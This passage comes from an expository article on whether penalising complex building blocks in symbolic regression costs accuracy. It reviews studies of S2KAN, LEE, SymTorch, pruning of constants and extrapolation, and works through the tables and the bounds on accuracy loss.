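Bagrow and Bongard ran similar checks on the other datasets. For 92 wing-noise spectra that clearly decline after their peak, S2KAN reproduced the decline in 94.6% and the ordinary KAN in 70.1%. S2KAN predicted a critical temperature below absolute zero for 2.65% of the superconductors, and the ordinary KAN did so for 5.10%. Bagrow and Bongard caution that the two networks differ in their loss and regularisation as well as in their atoms, so the checks don't show that the atoms made the difference. Still, somebody who wants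 to know how strength depends on age would probably find an R² of 0.894 with the right trend more useful than 0.915 with the wrong one.

The opposite happened with a simulated food chain of plants, herbivores and carnivores. Its populations are chaotic, so two almost identical starting states drift apart exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast they do so, is 0.00814, so a small difference grows about 2.7-fold every 120 time units. The networks had to predict the next state from the current one.

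| Network | Parameters | One-step error | Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KAN | 405 | 0.000050 | 0.00666 |
| S2KAN, a tenth of the standard penalty | 178 | 0.000088 | 0.00664 |
| S2KAN, standard penalty | 88 | 0.000271 | 0.00001 |

At the standard penalty, the error was 0.00027, more than five times that of the ordinary KAN, and the chaos disappeared. A user who checked only this small error would not notice that the network describes a different kind of system. With the weaker penalty, the median network stayed chaotic, but the exponent was still near zero in about a quarter of the runs.

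On the Ikeda map, a chaotic model from optics, S2KAN at the standard penalty had 60% fewer parameters than the ordinary KAN and less than a quarter of its error, so this weakness isn't general to chaotic systems. However, one network in ten settled into the wrong long-run behaviour. In both tests, the dictionary included fractions modelled on the true equations, an advantage that a user with an unknown system wouldn't have.

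### Fewer terms and shorter formulas

The loss was much larger in a study of asthma. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (Colen, Werner and colleagues, 2026) used air pollution, weather, positive COVID-19 tests and neighbourhood conditions to predict how many children in coastal Virginia would need acute care for asthma each day. Sparse regression selected terms from a dictionary of 83: the inputs, their squares, their pairwise products, and indicators for the weekday and month. The sum of the selected terms gives the logarithm of the visit rate.

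The penalty here acts on the number of terms, through the threshold on coefficients, and Colen and colleagues tried 25 thresholds. Models with fewer than 10 terms predicted worse than an ordinary linear model. Accuracy kept rising as the threshold let in more terms, up to all 83, but the gains were small after about 40. They settled on a model at that point:

| Model | Parameters | Test R² | Mean absolute error (visits) |
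|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 28 | 0.270 | 2.94 |
| Sparse regression | 45 | 0.399 | 2.64 |
| Neural network | about 73,000 | 0.645 | 2.04 |

Adding more terms from the same dictionary would not have closed the gap to the neural network, since the gains had almost stopped. Colen and colleagues suggest that second-order polynomials can only approximate what the network computes. If so, restricting the dictionary to simple atoms reduces accuracy more here than limiting how many are used. But the network can also combine many inputs at once, so the dictionary may be missing products of three or more variables rather than sines or exponentials.

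Part of the network's lead may also come from how the models were tested. Colen and colleagues tested each model on zip codes left out of its training data, but over the same days. The weather and the COVID-19 counts nearly identify the day, so a large network could learn that visits were high on particular days and apply this to the new zip codes. That would not help it predict next year's visits.

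When a method counts nodes, the loss can be of a similar size. Chu, Vishwanath and Ganesh (2026), in *Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement*, present LEE, a neural network that proposes a formula for a dataset, takes its own proposal back as input together with the data, and produces a better one. Candidates score R² minus 0.002 for every node. They compare LEE with published results for 19 other programs, including these on 63 datasets with no known true formula:

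| Program | Mean nodes | Mean test R² |
|---|---|---|
| LEE | 9 | 0.559 |
| DSR | 10 | 0.562 |
| GP-GOMEA | 30 | 0.738 |
| GenSR | 35 | 0.842 |
| Operon | 66 | 0.794 |
| SBP-GP | 634 | 0.787 |

The best accuracy rises with formula length only up to 35 nodes. Long formulas can still be inaccurate, and one program in the comparison averaged 2,240 nodes and an R² of 0.211. The most accurate program's formulas average 35 nodes and are typically longer than any in the quiz by Virgolin and colleagues.

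LEE's penalty of 0.002 per node is too weak to explain why its R² is 0.28 lower than GenSR's. With the penalty, LEE's formulas score about 0.559 − 0.018 = 0.541 on average, and GenSR's longer formulas would score 0.842 − 0.070 = 0.772. LEE evidently fails to find these longer formulas, although they are better by its own measure. Chu and colleagues say that their network's training examples bias it towards simple forms. Comparisons between different programs therefore overstate the accuracy lost to simplicity, because they also include differences in how well each program searches.

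Strictly limiting the number of constants also reduces accuracy. Cohen, Beykal and Bollas (2025), in *Selection of Fitness Criteria for Learning Interpretable PDE Solutions via Symbolic Regression*, searched for formulas that solve a given differential equation. With BIC as the criterion, they found an exact solution of Laplace's equation and formulas with an R² of 0.998 for Burgers' equation and 0.957 for a nonlinear wave equation. They also tried an estimate of each formula's probability that includes the Bayes D-optimality criterion, which rewards formulas whose constants the data determine precisely. This limited the formulas to three or four constants and made them less accurate. They recommend using a simpler complexity measure during the search and checking the constants afterwards, which is similar to Kronberger and colleagues' advice about description length.

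### Formulas in place of parts of a network

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) replace one part of a trained neural network at a time. Their program records the part's inputs and outputs, runs PySR on those records, and puts the resulting formulas in the part's place. The rest of the network can then continue training.

They tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains a block whose input and output are lists of numbers too long for PySR. So they compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8, and fitted one formula for each of the 8. They measured the loss of accuracy by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better.

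Replacing the least important block raised perplexity by 0.444, made the model 2.4% faster and saved 158 MB of memory. Replacing four blocks made it 9.8% faster and cut memory use by 10.7%, but raised perplexity by up to 3 points, or roughly 10% more prediction loss. Most of the increase came from compressing the numbers. When Tan and colleagues did this but kept the original block, perplexity rose by nearly as much.

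The formulas therefore lose little accuracy beyond what the compression had already lost. However, even a short formula would mean little to a person, because each of the 32 inputs is a weighted mixture of the numbers inside the model. The benefits in this experiment are speed and lower memory use.

### Removing parts after the search

Accuracy can also improve when a method removes parts of a formula. Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models*, start from a formula that a search has already found. Their method goes through its constants and asks whether the data are compatible with a value that would simplify the formula:

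- zero, which removes a term that the constant multiplies;
- one, for a constant that the data can't determine;
- infinity, which for positive x removes e^(−kx) when k is the constant;
- the same value as another constant, or its negative.

The method then refits the smaller formula and estimates its error by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the formula to part of the data and tests it on the rest. It accepts the smaller formula if this error rises by no more than 10%. It uses BIC only to choose between candidates that cross-validation can't separate.

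The table shows how often the method brought a formula closer to the true, noise-free function. The test covered every formula on the Pareto fronts of six searches. The data came from two known functions of ten inputs, only five of which affect the output. One function is 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅, and the other adds up separate effects of the five inputs.

| Function | Data points | Noise (standard deviation) | Changed formulas that improved | Median fall in MSE |
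|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sine | 100 | 0.5 | 70.0% | about 50% |
| With sine | 100 | 1 | 83.9% | about 50% |
| With sine | 100 | 13.6 | 95.7% | about 50% |
| Additive | 50 | 1 | 49.2% | about 0 |
| Additive | 100 | 1 | 72.2% | 32.8% |
| Additive | 1,000 | 1 | 91.5% | 15.0% |

In five of the six settings, the typical changed formula became both shorter and more accurate. The formulas for each setting come from a single search, so the percentages could change if the search were repeated. Still, the direction is the same in five settings, and it makes sense that a formula should predict better without superfluous parts.

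One of the smaller tests shows that a formula can fit the data worse and still predict held-out data better. The starting formula contained a fraction whose denominator came close to zero, which let the formula overfit by bending sharply to pass near individual data points. Removing the fraction worsened the fit to the full dataset by about 80 points of BIC, but the cross-validated error fell from about 2.5 to 0.02.

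This method doesn't replace one function with another, so it can't turn a sine into a polynomial. Its results support removing parts that do nothing, which is the easiest kind of simplification to justify.

### Raising the price of a sine and nothing else

None of these studies varied only the weights of individual atoms. S2KAN gives every atom a weight of 1, LEE counts nodes, the asthma study drops small coefficients, and the pruning method removes constants wherever they appear. SymTorch gives a sine or an exponential a weight of 3 by default, but Tan and colleagues mainly compare their formulas with neural networks rather than with formulas found using other weights. Virgolin and colleagues' search with the survey score comes closest, but that score changes the weights of length and nesting as well as those of nonlinear functions.

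The scoring rule does limit how much accuracy a higher price can cost. Let g be the formula with the lowest score when a sine costs 1, and f the formula with the lowest score when a sine costs 6. Write C₆ for total complexity at the higher price. Because f wins at that price,

MSE(f) + λC₆(f) ≤ MSE(g) + λC₆(g)

and therefore

MSE(f) − MSE(g) ≤ λ × (C₆(g) − C₆(f)).

Suppose g has one sine, f has none, and f has at least as many nodes as g, which is usual when a polynomial replaces a sine. Then g's complexity exceeds f's by at most 5, so the MSE can rise by at most 5λ. Each further sine in g raises this limit by 5λ.

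PySR's rule of thumb sets λ to between a tenth and a fifth of the lowest expected loss. If g reaches that loss, the higher penalty can raise the MSE by 50 to 100% for each sine it removes. Doubling the MSE lowers an R² of 0.99 only to 0.98, but it lowers an R² of 0.90 to 0.80, which most users would notice.

The weighted version of BIC has a tighter limit. Raising the weight of a sine from 1 to 6 can multiply the MSE by at most N^(5/N) per sine, an increase of 26% with 100 data points and 3.5% with 1,000. PySR's default rule for picking from the front excludes formulas whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest, so it caps the increase at 50% whatever the weights are.

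These limits are worst cases, and the actual loss of accuracy may be far smaller. For the example pair, with x between −0.5 and 0.5 and a measurement scatter of 0.05, the quadratic's MSE is only 0.3% higher than that of exp(sin(x)). But the limits hold only if the search finds the formula with the lowest score. The cap in PySR also depends on the lowest loss on the list, which may be higher if the complexity assigned to a sine pushes good formulas over the size limit. Most importantly, the limits apply only to the data used for fitting.

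### Predictions outside the range of the data

At x = 3, the quadratic 1 + x + x²/2 gives 8.5 and exp(sin(x)) gives about 1.15. If exp(sin(x)) generated the data, a penalty that led to the quadratic loses almost no accuracy between −0.5 and 0.5, but the prediction at 3 is more than seven times the true value. If the quadratic generated the data, a method that returned exp(sin(x)) would predict less than a seventh of the true value at 3. The formula that extrapolates correctly is the one that resembles the process behind the data, whether or not it is simpler.

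The loss of accuracy is easier to see when the data cover a wider range. Suppose the true formula is exp(sin(x)) and the measurements are noise-free and evenly spread over an interval. The quadratic with the best constants then reaches an R² of 0.9995 between −1 and 1, but only 0.56 over a full cycle from −π to π. A cubic reaches 0.94 over the full cycle, but it needs at least 13 nodes, and beyond the cycle it grows without limit while exp(sin(x)) repeats. A user with data from a full cycle would see the loss in the test error and could decide whether to accept it, but a user who had only data from the narrow interval would have no test points that could show it.

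Penalties designed for readability don't protect against wild extrapolation. A sine stays between −1 and 1 for any x, while a fraction can grow without bound as its denominator approaches zero. Tan and colleagues report an example but don't comment on it. They used PySR to describe how a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, adds two three-digit numbers. The plain sum was on the Pareto front, but PySR's score selected a longer formula containing 1/(x₀ − 70.16), where x₀ is the first number. This fraction is small for three-digit numbers, but it is about −6 at x₀ = 70 and grows in magnitude as x₀ approaches 70.16. By default, SymTorch assigns a complexity of 1 to a reciprocal and 3 to a sine. That is reasonable for readability, but for extrapolation the reciprocal should have the larger penalty.

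Ramlan and Kronberger (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, describe extreme predictions outside the training data as a known problem with formulas from genetic programming. They tested on six datasets whether adding artificial data reduces the problem. They first ran PySR with arithmetic, logarithms and sines. They then used a trained model to generate artificial points near the edge of the data, which they defined as the tenth of the data in the sparsest regions, and ran PySR again with those points added. From each search they kept the formula with the highest PySR score and the one with the lowest error.

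The results were mixed, but in all six datasets the formula with the highest score predicted better in the sparse regions when the artificial points came from the formula with the lowest error. The gain was below 2% on two datasets, both about wine quality. The improvement suggests that the more accurate formula had captured something that the higher-scoring one had missed. The experiment doesn't show which of the two extrapolates better, however, because it compares each formula only with itself, before and after adding the extra data. Ramlan and Kronberger also observed that formulas that performed well where data are dense almost always performed well where data are sparse. This is somewhat reassuring for users who can test only inside their data, but sparse regions at the edge are a much milder test than x = 3 in the example pair.

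Tan and colleagues provide better evidence that formulas can extrapolate more accurately than a neural network. They simulated the Lorenz system, a set of three chaotic equations from weather research, and trained a network on a single trajectory. They then replaced the central part of the network with formulas. The network was more accurate on the training trajectory, but the version with formulas had a much lower average error on 200 new trajectories with random starting points. They think the network had overfitted to its one trajectory. The formulas were not the true Lorenz equations, but they reproduced the characteristic two-lobed shape of the system's trajectories. However, the experiment compared formulas with a network, not simple atoms with complicated ones.

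Restricting the search to formulas with a required shape, such as always rising, is a more direct way to control behaviour outside the data. Ramlan and Kronberger discuss earlier work, led by Kronberger, in which this restriction improved predictions outside the training range, especially with noisy data. For concrete, a user could require that strength never falls with age and choose the weights of the atoms for readability alone.

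### The dispute over whether there is a trade-off

The statistician Breiman described an "Occam dilemma" in which simpler models tend to be less accurate. Rudin argues that this is not true in general, because Breiman's simple models were linear models and decision trees that nobody had properly optimised. Computers can now search for the best small model directly, and it is often about as accurate as a large one.

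Noise can make many models about equally accurate. When it does, some of them are probably simple, and a user who finds one loses almost no accuracy.

Some of the evidence fits Rudin's view well. In the pruning experiment by Guidetti and colleagues, the share of changed formulas that improved rose from 70% to 96% as the noise increased. S2KAN matched or beat the ordinary KAN on wing noise and power plant output with fewer functions. It fell behind on the noise-free textbook functions, where Rudin expects less benefit from simplicity.

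The asthma results look like a counterexample, because the sparse regression explained far less of the variation in daily visits than the neural network did, even though daily visits are noisy. Rudin could answer that a linear model and a sum of quadratic terms are the kind of simple model that make simple models look worse than they are, and that a well-optimised small decision tree might have come closer to the network's accuracy. That is a fair defence of simple models in general, but not of a penalty on sines and exponentials. A set of good models could include a short formula with an exponential but no short polynomial. The aluminium curve that Kacprzyk and van der Schaar fitted comes close to this.

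Another objection is that a simple, accurate model may exist that the program fails to find. LEE's results on the Strogatz problems, a set of 14 simulated systems of differential equations, are an example. Without noise, its formulas averaged 8 nodes and an R² of 0.854, while a program called MDL reached 0.990 with 14 nodes. A user who had only LEE's formulas would have concluded that simplicity requires giving up a lot of accuracy.

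A user can measure the trade-off on a single dataset by running the search once with every building block at weight 1 and once with the intended weights, repeating both with several random seeds, and comparing the errors on data that neither search has used. If the errors differ by less than they vary between seeds, favouring simpler building blocks caused no measurable loss of accuracy within the range of that data.
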